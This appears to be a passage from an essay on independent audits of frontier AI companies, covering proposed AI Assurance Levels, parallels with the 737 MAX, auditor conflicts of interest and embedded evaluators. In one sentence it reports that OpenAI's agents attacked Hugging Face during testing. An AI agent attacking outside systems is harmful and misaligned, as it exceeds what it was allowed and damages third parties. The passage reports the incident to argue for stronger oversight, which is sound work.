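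An auditor might read the records of a model's training, examine its internal workings, interview staff and review how managers decided to release the model. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. This is a practical answer to companies that dismiss critics for not having seen secret data.

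Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditors had to take on trust.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. For example, an auditor might report that a model refused to help with cyberattacks in her tests, but she might have to take the company's word that customers use the same model.

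At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. They would be better able to judge whether the company protects its models from theft, or whether staff are using an unreleased model dangerously.

At AAL-3, auditors would take even less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and procedures. AAL-4 is the only level at which they could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

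Two of the other proposals from Brundage and colleagues match lessons from the 737 MAX. They warn auditors against judging a whole system by examining one part in isolation, as happened with the sensor that fed MCAS. They also want every audit to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. Under that rule, Boeing's safety assessment would have lapsed when the software moved beyond Revision C. AI companies change their models and the surrounding software so often that an audit could be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automatic monitoring between the deeper reviews.

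They also expect conflicts of interest, because auditors usually depend on payment from the company they audit. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already test AI systems and would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but prospective auditors shouldn't be the only ones to decide what counts as a good audit.

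Even an AAL-4 audit that proved a company had hidden nothing would not establish whether its model was safe, because the company might not know either. While OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, the researchers in charge could have honestly told an auditor that they knew of no problem. To find dangers that the company has missed, auditors need to run their own experiments. Better methods for understanding trained models would help both auditors and companies.

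### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI and for independent third parties to help evaluate models. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. By early October these commitments were less than four weeks old, too recent to judge by their results. Irving thought the general response inadequate. According to SMARTmania, he said that companies exaggerated how much they needed to coordinate and could simply stop on their own.

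Unlike METR and Redwood, which arrived after the attack, an embedded evaluator could question the design of a test before it ran and ask to see the messages between agents as they were being sent. She could also hear which results made the engineers uneasy, as Downer hoped aviation regulators would. That matters more for AI than for aircraft, because design documents contain fewer of the reasons for trusting an AI system.

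Unlike an aviation designee, an outside expert on AI risk would not be the developer's employee. But she would work beside its staff every day and need their cooperation, so she could come to share their assumptions. She would also need enough time and computing power to run her own experiments, or she would end up only checking the company's calculations.

Her contract would have to specify who paid her and whether she could examine models before their release, choose her own tests, and publish an objection without the company's consent. The word "embedded" doesn't settle these questions. If the company could end her contract or withhold her report, the public would learn almost nothing from hearing that she had raised no alarm.
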